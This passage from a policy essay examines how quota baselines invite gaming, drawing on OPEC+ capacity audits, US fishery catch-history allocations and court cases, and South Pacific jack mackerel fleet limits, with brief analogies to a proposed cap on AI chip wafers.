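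In June 2023 the UAE and several other producers won higher baselines, while Nigeria and Angola had to accept much lower ones. Angola left OPEC at the start of 2024, after 16 years as a member, because its new target was lower than the one it had asked for.

Ministers had planned new baselines for 2025. The consultancies Rystad, Wood Mackenzie and IHS made independent assessments, but members argued over the process and the start date moved to 2026 and then 2027, according to Argus Media's *Opec+ to discuss update to production capacities* (2025). By then Iraq and Nigeria were pressing for higher baselines, and it was unclear whether either had added any capacity.

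### From wells to quotas

In May 2025 ministers told OPEC's Secretariat to design a way of assessing each member's "maximum sustainable production capacity". They approved the design on 30 November 2025. It defines capacity as the average crude oil output a country can reach within 90 days and then sustain for a year, after allowing for planned maintenance (Argus Media, *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines*, 2025).

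The 90-day limit excludes oil that a country could produce only after years of construction, and the requirement to sustain the rate for a full year excludes short bursts that would damage the wells. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises oil-importing countries, also allows 90 days but requires only that the rate last for "an extended period", which analysts often take to mean several months. PE Media Network considers the OPEC+ definition the strictest in use.

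The Dallas firm DeGolyer and MacNaughton, which had certified Saudi Aramco's reserves, took on the audits of 19 of the 22 members. Its engineers were to examine the age and condition of wells, the pressure in the fields, approved projects and drilling schedules. Russia, Venezuela and Iran, all under American sanctions, objected to a US company doing the work. In *OPEC+ Members to Undergo Annual Oil Capacity Audit Under New Plan*, Lawler, Ghaddar and Astakhova (2025) reported that an Indian firm would probably assess Russia and Venezuela, and that Iran had chosen to have its capacity inferred from its output. The alliance therefore planned to compare members using two sets of auditors and, for Iran, no audit. One of their sources said this flexibility was necessary to reach an agreement.

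The assessments were to run from January to September 2026. Each member's capacity would then inform its baseline, and ministers would subtract any agreed cut from the baseline to get the quota. In their statement, reprinted in SHANA's *40th OPEC+ meeting sets course for market stability through 2026*, ministers said only that they would use capacity as a "reference" for the 2027 baselines, which left open how closely baselines would follow capacity. They also remained free to raise or lower total output as the market changed. The cap was therefore soft, and the total might be higher if the industry's measured capacity was higher.

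### Iran's three months

Iran's figure for 2027 was to be its average output in August, September and October 2026. The numbers would come from Argus Media and other outside analysts whose estimates OPEC already used. Iran knew the dates eight months in advance.

A reference period announced that far ahead rewards a sprint. Iran could have postponed maintenance until November, run its wells harder than they could stand for a year, and offered discounts to shift the extra oil. An additional barrel a day over those 92 days would have raised its baseline by a barrel a day for all 365 days of 2027. Before any cut, then, each extra barrel pumped in the window would have brought permission to pump about four the next year. Other members had to satisfy an engineer that they could sustain their rate through a year of normal upkeep. (The rule had a drawback for Iran too, since wells that stood idle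 because sanctions had scared off buyers would count for nothing.)

War almost certainly made the incentive irrelevant. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the war was in its tenth month when ministers met in late November (Associated Press, *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets*, 2026). Because the war covered the whole window, Iran's output in those months is little evidence of whether it would have raised production to inflate its baseline in peacetime.

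The war did expose a different weakness of baselines based on current output. A producer can lose share because of bad luck in the reference period. Iraq ships most of its oil through the Gulf, and its exports fell from about 99.8 million barrels in February to 9.88 million in April, according to Xinhua's *Iraq denies plans to leave OPEC, emphasizes production quota reevaluation* (2026). A baseline set from April's exports would have been about a tenth of one set from February's. Measuring capacity avoids this problem, but someone then has to judge which losses are temporary. Russia pumped 8.4 million barrels a day in October 2026 against a quota of almost 10 million. Every country in that position could plausibly say it would recover, according to Jorge Leon of Rystad Energy in Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets*.

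### A race every year

The alliance planned to repeat the audit every year. Members would prepare their data in January and February, and work on updating the following year's baselines would start in March. The Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said the process "rewards those who invest in their upstream", meaning in finding and producing oil, and that the assessments would take account of planned drilling and new projects.

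While the 2018 baselines lasted, a new well did not raise a country's quota until ministers agreed to renegotiate, which happened rarely and with much bad feeling. Under a yearly audit, the well counts toward the baseline from the next assessment for as long as it can produce. A country that neglects its fields also loses baseline. With 4 million barrels a day of capacity, all of it declining at 8 percent a year, a country would have to add 320,000 barrels a day every year just to keep its baseline. If it stopped investing for three years, it would lose more than a fifth of its baseline, where under the old system it would have lost none.

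Under repeated audits, members have to keep adding capacity to maintain their share, because their own fields decline and their rivals keep drilling. But new capacity gains a member less in any single year than it would in a one-off contest, because an audited baseline counts a well only while it works, whereas a permanent baseline would still reflect it after it ran dry. Members would therefore probably spend more steadily and keep spending, rather than rush to add capacity before a deadline.

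PE Media Network warned of such a "capacity race", which could leave members with a large surplus and crash the price if they released it. This is still only a forecast. Lawler and colleagues reported in late 2025 that the alliance's spare capacity was dwindling after years of low investment. The war then disrupted the Gulf, and OPEC+ has not yet set a quota from an audited figure. In any case, it would be hard to tell whether a member was drilling to raise its baseline or to supply customers.

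OPEC+ may also want some of the expansion. It lost market share to the United States, Guyana and Brazil between 2016 and 2024, and PE Media Network reads the audit partly as a way to encourage members to grow again. Governments capping AI wafers would have the opposite aim. A yearly audit of fabs would reward chipmakers for continuing to build the spare capacity that the MIRI draft is meant to prevent.

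Because the audit counts planned projects, a government can still overstate its capacity a little by scheduling wells it never drills, though the next audit should catch this. The gain is limited anyway, because a country can't use a quota larger than the amount it can pump. If ministers cut every baseline by 10 percent, a country able to pump 5 million barrels a day would get a quota of 4.5 million with an accurate baseline. Inflating the baseline to about 5.6 million would let it pump at full capacity, and inflating it further would gain nothing until the country had built more wells. With a smaller cut, there would be less to gain from overstating capacity.

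### Why the UAE did not wait

The UAE left both OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026, according to The Times of Central Asia's *OPEC*, while the assessments were still under way. It had seemed the member most likely to gain from the audit, because it had kept adding capacity after its 2023 increase, still wanted a higher target, and was likely to get credit for the investment under the new process. Hürriyet Daily News attributed the exit to the UAE's plan to increase production sharply in the coming years and its anger at quotas set under Saudi leadership.

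The audit could never have given the UAE all it wanted. In the invented example above, a country with 4 million barrels a day of capacity pumps 2.7 million on the old baseline and 3.6 million on an up-to-date one. Outside the alliance, it can pump the full 4 million while the remaining members' cuts help keep the price up. Correcting the baseline narrows the gap between quota and capacity, but some gap remains as long as ministers want cuts, and it is widest for the country that has built the most capacity. The war and pressure from Washington were straining the alliance in the same months, so the quota may not explain the timing.

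At their June meeting, the remaining members' ministers stressed the importance of finishing the assessment for every country, in a statement that Al Riyadh Daily reprinted as *41st OPEC and non-OPEC Ministerial Meeting*.

### Iraq's objection

In mid-November 2026 OPEC's secretary-general, Haitham Al Ghais, announced that OPEC+ had for the first time established members' capacities "through an independent and objective process". Within two weeks the press reported objections. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reported that the assessment gave Iraq 4.9 million barrels a day, while Bloomberg, as relayed by Hürriyet Daily News, put the figure at 5 million. Iraq claimed 5.2 million.

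A gap of 200,000 or 300,000 barrels a day is small compared with the reserve claims of the 1980s, when the UAE nearly tripled its figure. The audits probably helped keep the gap small, since a government will hesitate to exaggerate capacity that engineers are about to inspect, but nobody knows what Iraq would have claimed without them. Capacity is also easier to check than oil underground, and producers had less to gain from exaggerating because OPEC+ had unwound two large layers of cuts by September 2026.

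The gap still matters a great deal to Iraq. In September 2025 Argus Media reported that the IEA put the alliance's capacity at 47.9 million barrels a day, while estimates by Argus and other outside analysts put its August output at an average of 42.4 million. If ministers shared out that output strictly by capacity, raising Iraq from 4.9 to 5.2 million would bring it roughly 240,000 more barrels a day, all of them at other members' expense. At the $90.84 a barrel that Brent crude fetched just before the November meeting, that is nearly $8 billion a year before costs. (The totals include the UAE, and ministers follow no such strict formula, so this is only a rough guide.)

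Kazakhstan's position is less clear. Astakhova and colleagues reported that it also considered its assessment too low. Its energy ministry denied being dissatisfied and blamed anonymous sources, according to *Казахстан опроверг сообщения Reuters о разногласиях с ОПЕК+* in the Atyrau newspaper Aq Zhaiyq. A higher baseline would be useful to Kazakhstan, which in October 2025 was pumping 144,000 barrels a day above its target, the largest excess in the alliance.

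Iraq appears to have wanted far more than a corrected measurement. Reuters' *Iraq considers suspending Opec membership* (2026) reported that Iraq was in talks to raise its quota to 5.9 million barrels a day, about 20 percent above the auditors' lower figure and 13 percent above the capacity Iraq claimed. In an oil analyst's newsletter, *OPEC Takes An Indefinite Breather*, Johnston (2026) described the capacity estimate Iraq was insisting on as unreasonably high.

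The demand makes more sense as a claim about future production and need. Iraq's oil ministry had argued in June that the quota should rise along with its plans to expand production, and Iraq has long complained that limits on output deprive it of money for reconstruction. Engineers can estimate what a country's wells will yield next year, but the audit could not settle the political question of whether a country recovering from war deserves a larger share than its capacity would justify.

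### Postponement and the threat to leave

Ministers met online on 29 November and endorsed the capacity assessment, according to Guárate's *Opep y aliados ratifican cooperación y fijan reunión para junio de 2027* (2026), but did not use it. Some countries had asked for more discussion with the consultants, which is due to finish by the end of March 2027. Ministers plan to decide on the new baselines on 6 June, or sooner if the market allows, according to Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026). Leon said the group had "bought time rather than resolved its problems". Delegates expected the existing output targets to stay in force for the first quarter.

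Delay benefits the countries whose capacity has fallen, because they keep quotas they can't fill. Leon expected the alliance to enter 2027 producing over 2 million barrels a day less than its quotas allowed. The countries whose capacity had fallen didn't need to oppose the audit in public while Iraq was opposing it, though no report suggests that any of them encouraged Iraq.

The day after the meeting, Reuters reported that Iraq was considering suspending its membership. A senior Iraqi energy official said Baghdad preferred suspension to leaving outright, according to Al-Monitor's *Iraq leans toward OPEC suspension after capacity review dispute* (2026). The oil ministry soon denied the report. *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment* (Lee, 2026) describes Iraq's disagreement over capacity as "purely technical" and involving no quarrel with Saudi Arabia.

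Much the same had happened on 25 June. Hürriyet Daily News' *Iraq may leave OPEC unless output quota is raised* reported a ministry spokesman saying that without a higher quota Iraq would have to decide whether to stay. The ministry denied the same day that the government had raised the idea of withdrawing. Iraq let the threat circulate twice and disowned it both times, which looks more like bargaining than preparation to leave. But Angola and the UAE did leave, so other members can't safely assume Iraq is bluffing. Iraq also loses little by waiting until June, since it has kept its existing target and its say over whether the auditors' figure ever takes effect.

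## Catch history in national fisheries

Fisheries regulators have divided catch limits by formula well over a hundred times, usually starting from what each boat or owner caught in the past. OPEC's members never agreed on a formula for dividing production limits, and OPEC+ has one but has not yet used it.

An individual fishing quota gives its holder a percentage of the total catch that regulators allow each year. Under the older system, regulators set a total and let everyone fish until the fleet had caught it, so owners bought faster boats to beat each other to the fish. Alaska's halibut season shrank to two or three days a year in the main fishing areas. An owner with a guaranteed share can wait for good weather and prices, and in most programmes can also sell or lease the share. Regulators set the total mainly by the state of the fish stock, so the total works much like a fixed cap.

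*How Have Catch Shares Been Allocated?* (Lynham, 2012) compiles a database of 158 large fisheries that had adopted tradable quotas by 2004. Regulators divided all or nearly all of the quota by past catch in 54 percent of them, and at least part of it in 91 percent. Giving existing owners free quota wins their consent and recognises what they have invested. Most economists would prefer auctions, which raise public money and don't favour incumbents, but only 3 percent of the fisheries relied on them. Estonia dropped its yearly auctions under pressure from the fishing industry, and Russia abandoned auctions in 2004.

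Another 6 percent of the fisheries used equal shares. Under equal sharing an owner gains nothing by catching more, but usually still needs a record of having fished, so even a small record can be worth a great deal. The National Research Council's *Sharing the Fish* (1999) describes a mixed scheme for wreckfish, a deepwater species off the southeastern United States. Two boats began fishing for it in 1987, and 80 had permits by 1991. When quotas started in 1992, regulators divided half the catch by landings from 1987 to 1990. They split the other half equally among permit holders who had landed more than 5,000 pounds in either 1989 or 1990.

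Half of the 2-million-pound limit was split equally among 49 shareholders, giving each about 20,400 pounds. An owner who landed just over 5,000 pounds in a single season therefore gained the right to land about four times as much every year. The fishery was new and growing fast anyway, so the rush of boats doesn't prove that owners were seeking quota.

### The value of a catch record

If owners expect quotas to follow past catch, each fish they land brings in its sale price plus a small claim on future quota. Dakhlia and Marvasti, in *Did tradable quota rights really affect fleet size?*, roughly estimate the value of that claim for red snapper in the Gulf of Mexico. Suppose the right to land one pound a year leases for $1.50. At a 10 percent discount rate, the permanent right is worth $15. If regulators credit an owner's average catch over 15 years, the owner must land 15 pounds to earn one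 pound of permanent quota. Each pound landed is then worth an extra $1 in future quota, and an owner could sensibly land fish at a loss of up to that amount. Reef fish sold for about $3.30 a pound on the dock (in 2016 dollars), so the claim on future quota added nearly a third to the value of the catch.

This calculation ignores the delay between landing fish and receiving quota. The quotas began in 2007, so at the same discount rate the extra dollar was worth about 20 cents to someone landing fish in 1990 and 75 cents to someone landing them in 2004. The incentive to build a catch history therefore grows as quotas approach, then disappears at the cutoff date.

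An owner can build a catch record by putting an idle boat back to work, keeping a worn-out one going or fishing harder during the season. Dakhlia and Marvasti suspect that some Gulf owners also pursue cheap, unregulated species in the hope that these will later come under quotas. An owner could in principle report fish that nobody caught, but the evidence from American fisheries concerns extra boats rather than false reports. False reporting is harder where buyers keep records too. In the clam fishery described below, processors had to report how much they accepted and from whom, so a false logbook entry would have needed a processor's help.

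Fishing to build a catch record also depletes the stock that the quotas will divide. Costello and Grainger (2022), in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, used satellite tracks of boats to simulate a future quota market among 4,898 fishing firms on the high seas. Simulated firms that expected grandfathering depleted the stock more than they would have if they had expected no regulation. This result comes from a model of profit-seeking firms, so it shows how large the effect could be rather than what fishing firms have done. Costello and Grainger also cite an observed case in which fishing in an area more than doubled after governments announced a future marine reserve there. Those crews clearly responded to the announcement, although they were fishing ahead of a ban and had no quota to win.

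Red snapper provides some direct evidence. In US federal waters, regional councils draft fishing rules for the Secretary of Commerce to approve. The Gulf council held workshops and hearings on red snapper quotas between 1992 and 1995. It decided to base each operator's quota on its best two years of catches from 1990 to 1992 and planned to start in April 1996, but Congress imposed a moratorium on new quota programmes. The council began again when the moratorium ended, and in 2005 it announced quotas that would count catches up to the end of 2004.

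The number of active boats then fell from 960 in 2004 to 800 in 2006, before the quotas had started. That timing is consistent with owners having fished to build a catch record. But Hurricanes Katrina and Rita also wrecked many fishing boats on the Gulf coast in 2005, and the study doesn't compare the fishery with a similar one without quotas. When Dakhlia and Marvasti added the extra $1 a pound to their model, it predicted a fleet 40 to 50 percent larger before 2005, which was closer to the actual size. But they chose the $1 figure themselves, so the model shows only that fishing to build a catch record could explain the size of the fleet.

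### Surf clams and the idle boats

The Mid-Atlantic surf clam fishery allows a comparison between the years before and after boat owners expected quota based on past catch. Regulators closed the fishery to new boats in the late 1970s, leaving roughly 140 with permits. Owners of old boats kept their permits even if they seldom fished, because a permit added an estimated $50,000 to $150,000 to a boat's price. The National Research Council describes the result as a "ghost fleet". From the mid-1980s, owners expected regulators to hand out free quota according to each boat's past catch, and an idle boat would have no catch to count.

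*A Tale of Two Clams* (Brandt 2003) uses the logbooks of every boat active in the federal clam fishery from 1980 to 1995. The median number of boats fishing for surf clams was 119 in 1980–84 and 138 in 1985–89, while owners and regulators were negotiating over quotas. The number peaked at 144 in 1986, when practically every boat with a permit must have been at work. After the quotas began in 1990 and owners could combine them on fewer boats, the median fell to 56.

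Brandt compared surf clams with ocean quahogs, another clam, which mostly the same boats dredge from deeper water. Owners did not expect quotas for quahogs, although quahogs came under the same system in 1990. If owners were sending out boats just to build catch records, the surf clam fleet should have used more boats, fuel and labour for each clam it caught. Its productivity, measured as catch relative to these inputs, fell by 5.5 percent between the early and late 1980s, compared with 1.2 percent for quahogs. After the quotas began, productivity rose by 8.9 percent for surf clams and 3.7 percent for quahogs.

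The comparison is useful but rests on little data, since each period covers only five or six years. On Brandt's index, surf clam productivity fell from an average of 1.07 in the early 1980s to 1.01 in the late 1980s. That drop of 0.06 is about a third of the standard deviation in the first period, which was 0.18.

Regulators had also cut the hours each boat could spend on surf clams by 88 percent between 1983 and 1986, with no such limit on quahogs. An owner who wanted more hours needed a second boat, so there was a reason to revive idle boats even without any prospect of quotas. The cut would also have lowered productivity by itself, because it left boats tied up for most of the month. Causation may also run the other way, with more boats at sea leading regulators to cut the hours further. Prices support Brandt's explanation, because the average clam price hit its lowest recorded level in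 1987, which made it a poor year to bring a boat back for the clams alone. Owners probably revived some of the extra 19 boats to build catch records, but nobody can say how many.

The quota formula for Mid-Atlantic surf clams rewarded boat owners for catching more during the quota negotiations. Regulators based 80 percent of a boat's quota on its average catch between 1970 and the end of 1988, a period that included most of the negotiations. The other 20 percent depended on the boat's capacity. Owners could not add boats, but they could replace a small one with a larger one, and the number of boats in the largest class rose from 59 in 1980 to 75 in 1987.

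Brandt recommends setting a cutoff date before talks begin and giving quota to firms rather than boats, so that owners don't have to keep boats running to protect their claims. An AI wafer cap could create the same problem if governments assigned quota to each fab rather than each company, because a chipmaker would then have a reason to keep an obsolete fab running.

### Control dates and the Alaskan gap years

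American councils try to prevent this kind of rush by announcing a cutoff date, which they call a control date. While a council is still considering limits, it publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, warning that fishing after that date may not count towards a quota. The notice does not bind the council, which can later choose a different date or never adopt limits.

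In December 1985 the North Pacific council adopted a cutoff date of 26 September 1985 for sablefish in the Gulf of Alaska. The date had already passed, so nobody could rush to beat it. The notice appeared in February 1986. Five years later the council ignored the cutoff, according to a history by Alaska's Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission (CFEC). To receive sablefish quota under the final programme, an owner had to have landed fish in 1988, 1989 or 1990. Quota size depended on the owner's best five years from 1985 to 1990, and for anyone with five years of catches, at least four came after the old cutoff. The programme therefore gave quota to owners who had entered in 1988 despite the warning, but not to those who had left the fishery in September 1985.

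In the red snapper fishery, too, an owner who trusted the original 1990–1992 reference period and then cut back lost out to one who kept fishing until 2004. After a council has abandoned one reference period, owners have less reason to believe it will keep to the next one.

Halibut boat owners in Alaska came under the same rules as sablefish boat owners, except that their best five years could go back to 1984. In early 1989, when the council announced that it was considering limits for halibut, anyone could still build a catch record in two of the three qualifying years. The council refused to count 1991 or any later year. In its 1992 impact statement, it argued that counting 1991 would have drawn in new boats and rewarded owners who had fished harder in the hope that the qualifying period would be extended. The quotas took effect in 1995, leaving four "gap years" in which fishing earned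 no quota.

CFEC counted "fishing operations," each a pairing of a permit holder with a boat owner. The totals below add its figures for eight areas, so an operation that fished in two areas counts twice.

| Year | Halibut operations that later got quota in the area | Operations that got none there | Share of catch taken by those that got none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 3,936 | 1,266 | 17.0% |
| 1992 | 3,451 | 1,143 | 17.2% |
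| 1993 | 2,862 | 911 | 18.0% |
| 1994 | 2,836 | 1,000 | 18.6% |

There was no rush in the gap years. The number of operations fell by 26 percent and the catch by 14 percent, while operations without quota took a nearly steady share of the catch. CFEC also found that the proportion of first-time permit holders declined steadily, perhaps because people knew that quotas were coming. A credible cutoff should produce this pattern, but the table begins in 1991, so it can't show whether owners had inflated their catches in 1989 and 1990, or how many more boats would have come if 1991 had counted.

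The cutoff also excluded genuine fishers. Over the four years, 2,452 halibut operations fished in at least one area where they got no quota. Some had reason to doubt the warnings, since the council had discussed limits for a decade without adopting any.

### What the courts accepted

Some of the excluded fishermen sued. The main American fisheries law requires a council to consider "present participation in the fishery" when it limits access, but the final rule of November 1993 counted no fishing after 1990. One plaintiff said he had fished for halibut in 1975, every year from 1977 to 1987, and again in 1992. He received no quota because he had fished for salmon instead during the three qualifying years.

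The fishermen lost in *Alliance Against IFQs v. Brown* (1996), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judges could overturn the rule only if the Secretary of Commerce had acted arbitrarily, and they thought the Secretary had a good reason to stop counting at 1990. Including the years of deliberation would have encouraged the overinvestment and overfishing that the quotas were supposed to cure. Participation in 1988–1990 was also roughly "present" participation when the council began its work in 1990.

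But the Ninth Circuit called the case "troubling and difficult". The Secretary had taken 379 days to issue a rule that the law required within 110, which left the qualifying years further in the past. The court said the three-year gap "pushed the limits of reasonableness". A regulator that closes the reference period early can weaken its legal position if it then takes too long to issue the rule.

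In 2005 the Ninth Circuit upheld a fixed qualifying period for Pacific cod licences in *Yakutat Inc v. M Gutierrez*. According to the opinion, regulators licensed only boats that had caught a set amount in any two years from 1995 to 1998. The *Blue North* had caught enough in 1997 and 1999, but 1999 was one year too late, so it did not qualify.

A dispute over Pacific whiting tested how far regulators could rely on a control date. In 2011 a federal judge sent the whiting quotas back to the fisheries agency because it had not properly considered catches after the 2003 control date. The agency examined the later years, kept the same allocation and issued new regulations in 2013. In their appeal brief, Pacific Dawn (2014), the plaintiffs complained that quota had gone to holders of "latent", or unused, permits at the expense of people still fishing. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the agency in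 2016. So a council may keep an old control date, but it must consider later catches and explain why they should not count.

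## The South Pacific jack mackerel talks

A national regulator can impose a control date on boat owners, but nobody can impose one on governments negotiating a treaty, so a freeze on expansion needs the consent of the countries that want to expand. The talks on jack mackerel fishing in the South Pacific are the closest precedent for negotiating an AI wafer cap while chipmakers can still build. Governments agreed early on to stop adding ships, but two and a half years later they revised the agreement so that ships added in the meantime counted.

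People in Africa eat the Chilean jack mackerel, an oily fish, and factories elsewhere grind it into feed for salmon and pigs. It lives in the waters of Chile, Peru and Ecuador and on the high seas beyond, where no international body limited the catch. The total catch peaked at about five million tonnes in 1995, most of it Chilean, then collapsed and levelled off. After 2000, fleets from China, the European Union and elsewhere joined the fishery.

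In 2006 Australia, Chile and New Zealand opened talks to create the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO), which would manage the fishery. Its convention did not take effect until August 2012, according to a 2013 SPRFMO history that New Zealand (2023) submitted to a review panel.

### The standstill of 2007

Delegates meeting in Chile in May 2007 agreed that each participant would limit the total gross tonnage (a measure of volume) of its ships in the fishery in 2008 and 2009 to the 2007 level. SPRFMO's *Interim Measures Adopted by Participants in Negotiations* (2007) sets out the commitment, which was voluntary and not binding under international law.

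Almost eight months of the reference year remained. Participants did not have to report their 2007 tonnage until 1 January 2008, so a company that hurried could still add a ship to its country's baseline. SPRFMO's tonnage figures begin in 2007, so they can't show whether any company did.

Delegates also made an exception for countries that had fished there in the past but had no ships in the area in 2007. Those countries could enter in 2008 or 2009 if they exercised "voluntary restraint", which the text did not define. Without the exception, the freeze would have shut out Russia and kept Peru's fleet off the high seas, and both countries were in the talks. But the exception gave them two years to build the fishing record they lacked. Delegates had also promised to set new limits from 2010, so everyone knew when the freeze would end.

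### How the 2009 revision rewarded expansion

On 14 November 2009, the day they adopted the convention, delegates agreed on new limits. Each participant could keep the fleet tonnage it had in 2007, 2008 or 2009, according to SPRFMO's *Report on Interim Management Measures* (2010). If a country exceeded the standstill by sending another ship in 2009, that ship therefore raised its new limit. A country that had shrunk its fleet could still use its 2007 figure.

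| Gross tonnage active in the area | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0 | 4,638 | 74,470 |
| Peru | no report | no report | 75,416 |
| China | 55,508 | 55,508 | 74,352 |
| European Union | 62,999 | 58,592 | 74,184 |
| Chile | 103,849 | 58,354 | 62,540 |
| Vanuatu | 31,220 | 31,220 | 31,220 |

Vanuatu's figures and a small part of Chile's are in gross registered tons, an older unit that can give a different number for the same ship, so the totals are approximate. The count was also unstable. SPRFMO's version of 16 July 2010 listed 74,540 tons for Russia and 44,797 for Peru. Six days later, Peru's list had grown from 13 ships to 88.

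The new ceilings were provisional until participants reported their 2009 tonnage, which was due by 31 December. Russia's ceiling in the November agreement was 23,235 tons, but it later reported more than three times that amount. Peru's ceiling was 65,000 tons, and it reported 75,416 at the end of January, four weeks late. The secretariat presumed that these higher figures replaced those in the agreement.

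Delegates considered a cutoff date. SPRFMO's *Chair's Informal Discussion Paper Relating to Interim Measures for Pelagic Fisheries* proposed that participants who reported ships after a certain month in 2009 limit their catch to what they had landed by a set date. The draft left both dates blank. Delegates adopted a revision in which countries new to the fishery in 2009 promised only to restrain their catches voluntarily.

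China and the EU both exceeded their 2007 tonnage in 2009, and SPRFMO's *Report on Interim Management Measures* (2011) records their explanations. China said that two of its 13 ships had stopped fishing in 2007 and 2008 because their owners had management difficulties, and had then resumed. The EU at first said it had only substituted ships, but later said that three Polish ships had entered under the exception for countries with a past catch. The EU had its own 2007 baseline, but it used the exception for Poland, which had not fished that year. It said its ships in the area never exceeded 63,000 tons at any one time, yet it used two of the Polish ships to raise its 2010 ceiling to 78,600 tons.

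The standstill seems to have held in its first year. The combined fleet of all ten participants, including four too small to list above, fell from about 310,000 tons in 2007 to 236,000 in 2008, and no country with a 2007 baseline exceeded it. The total then rose to 417,000 in 2009. The ceilings for 2010, with the higher Russian and Peruvian figures, add up to about 496,000 tons, 60 percent more than the 2007 fleet. Because each participant could choose its best year, the combined limit was well above the largest fleet that had fished there in any of the three years.

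About 70 percent of the apparent growth in listed tonnage from 2007 to 2009 came from double counting and a single disputed ship. Three Russian trawlers switched to the Peruvian flag during 2009 under new names, and both countries counted them. The EU and Peru both counted the *Franziska*, which had moved from the Dutch flag to the Peruvian. The disputed ship was a Russian factory ship that probably never fished. Without it and the duplicates, the 2009 total is about 342,000 tons, 10 percent above 2007.

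### Were fleets racing to build a record?

A New Zealand coalition of environmental groups made that accusation during the November 2009 meeting. In Scoop's *Rules to manage the ghosts of South Pacific fish*, it complained that countries were rushing "to try to stack up a fishing and catch history", and accused the European Commission, Peru, Korea, China and Russia of blocking catch limits.

The industry partly agreed. Gerard van Balsfoort, president of a Dutch-based association of trawler owners, told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists that the South Pacific was one of the few places still open to newcomers. He said companies could see that too many ships would go, but those that waited too long risked being shut out (*'Free-for-all' decimates fish stocks in the southern Pacific*). This is good evidence that owners hurried to enter before a limit, but weaker evidence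 that they were trying to enlarge a baseline, since a company that only wanted to fish while it could would also hurry.

ICIJ reported that SPRFMO had decided at the outset to base future quotas on vessel tonnage from 2007 to 2009. The 2007 text contains no such rule, and when SPRFMO divided up the catch in 2013, it based the shares on each country's 2010 catch. Fleets may have expected tonnage to count for more than it did, much as OPEC members raised their reported reserves in anticipation of a quota formula that was never adopted.

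If fleets had been racing to land more fish, catches should have risen along with tonnage. They did not.

| | Change in tonnage, 2007–2009 | Catch in 2007, tonnes | Catch in 2009, tonnes | Change in catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | +34% | 140,582 | 117,963 | −16% |
| European Union | +18% | 123,511 | 111,921 | −9% |
| Vanuatu | 0 | 112,501 | 79,942 | −29% |
| Korea | −29% | 10,940 | 13,759 | +26% |
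| Chile, high seas only | −40% | 262,617 | 343,135 | +31% |

One possible reason is that fish were becoming scarce. Vanuatu had four ships with the same total tonnage in both years, and their catch fell by 29 percent. If China's catch had fallen by the same proportion, it would have been about 100,000 tonnes, so the extra ships might account for the other 18,000. But Korea and Chile caught more fish with less tonnage, so Vanuatu's decline may not be typical.

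The way the secretariat counted ships offers a better explanation. It treated a ship as active if it had put gear in the water within the area to catch fish, and it added up the tonnage of every ship active at any point in the year. One tow was enough to count a trawler's full tonnage, so a country could raise its baseline without catching much. If a country replaced one active ship with another partway through the year, both counted.

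Peru's figures fit this explanation best. Its 88 ships caught only 13,326 tonnes in the area in 2009. In 2010 it reported 15,161 tons of active shipping, which matches the six ships on the secretariat's list, yet those six caught about 40,500 tonnes. The other 82 had helped raise Peru's ceiling and then stayed away. We would expect baseline gaming to produce a surge that stops at the cutoff. But many of the absent ships were small boats that Peru had said fished the high seas only occasionally, and they may have followed the fish back into Peruvian waters.

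### The *Lafayette*

The disputed factory ship was the *Lafayette*, a 750-foot former oil tanker. Pacific Andes, a Hong Kong seafood company, spent $100 million converting it to freeze fish from other ships. It sailed under the Russian flag and measured 49,173 tons, about two thirds of the tonnage Russia reported for 2009.

In early November 2009, Russia had four ships in the fishery and expected more, according to SPRFMO's *Report on Interim Management Measures* (2009). On 17 November, three days after delegates agreed that 2009 tonnage would count, Russia announced that the *Lafayette* would fish there that season. The secretariat had seen press reports calling it a processing ship, and asked whether it would fish. Russia replied that the ship would operate as a trawler, and on 30 December, one day before the deadline, reported that it was doing so.

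French officials inspected the ship in Tahiti on 24 January 2010. They found no fishing gear, a winch with no cable, and factory equipment that had never been used. Tracking records that Russia supplied in April showed the ship near Micronesia in the last four days of December, thousands of miles from the main fishery. The secretariat had left the ship off its list of active vessels in February but added it after receiving these records, because they placed it inside the treaty area.

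In July 2010 Russia began to report catches for the *Lafayette* as well as its tonnage. For 2010, Russia claimed 41,315 tonnes and Peru claimed 40,516. Peru's records showed that four of its ships had transferred 31,275 tonnes to the *Lafayette*, so most of the Russian claim was fish that Peru had also counted. The head of Pacific Andes told ICIJ that the ship could work as a pair trawler, holding one end of a net while another ship towed the other. But no other Russian ship was in the area that year, and Spanish inspectors concluded in December 2011 that the *Lafayette* was very unlikely ever to have been able to trawl this way.

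Russia stood by its figures. It said that the ship held valid certificates as a fishing vessel, and that under Russian practice a ship with a large quota could hire others to help fill it. On that view, the catch belonged to the ship with the quota, even if other ships caught the fish. The inflation here came from relabelling real catch, which two countries then claimed.

The claim mattered because scientists had called for immediate cuts. In January 2011, delegates agreed to limit each participant's catch that year to 60 percent of what it had caught in 2010. Since 2010 was already over, nobody could raise their baseline by fishing harder, but countries could still dispute who had caught what. Because each limit depended only on the participant's own catch, accepting Russia's figure in full would have added about 24,800 tonnes to the total allowed without reducing anyone else's limit.

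Between April and June 2011, China, Chile, the EU and Korea all wrote to the secretariat or the chairman about the ship or the accuracy of catch figures, even though the reported Russian catch took no quota from them. They probably objected because they were all fishing the same shrinking stock, so another country's extra catch left fewer fish for them, and because they expected the figures to matter in later allocations. Still, the secretariat did not remove the Russian catch from its tables until March 2012, more than two years after the French inspection. Delegates could not agree to remove the ship's tonnage, so they left it in and added a footnote about the dispute.

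### Russia's objection

At its first meeting as a full organisation, in early 2013, SPRFMO replaced the proportional limits with a fixed cap of 360,000 tonnes and divided it in proportion to 2010 catches. Russia had no 2010 catch apart from the *Lafayette*'s, which the others refused to count, so its share was zero. Chile got 66 percent, the EU and China about 9 percent each, and Peru nearly 6 percent. The other countries then gave Chile a tenth of their allocations for that year.

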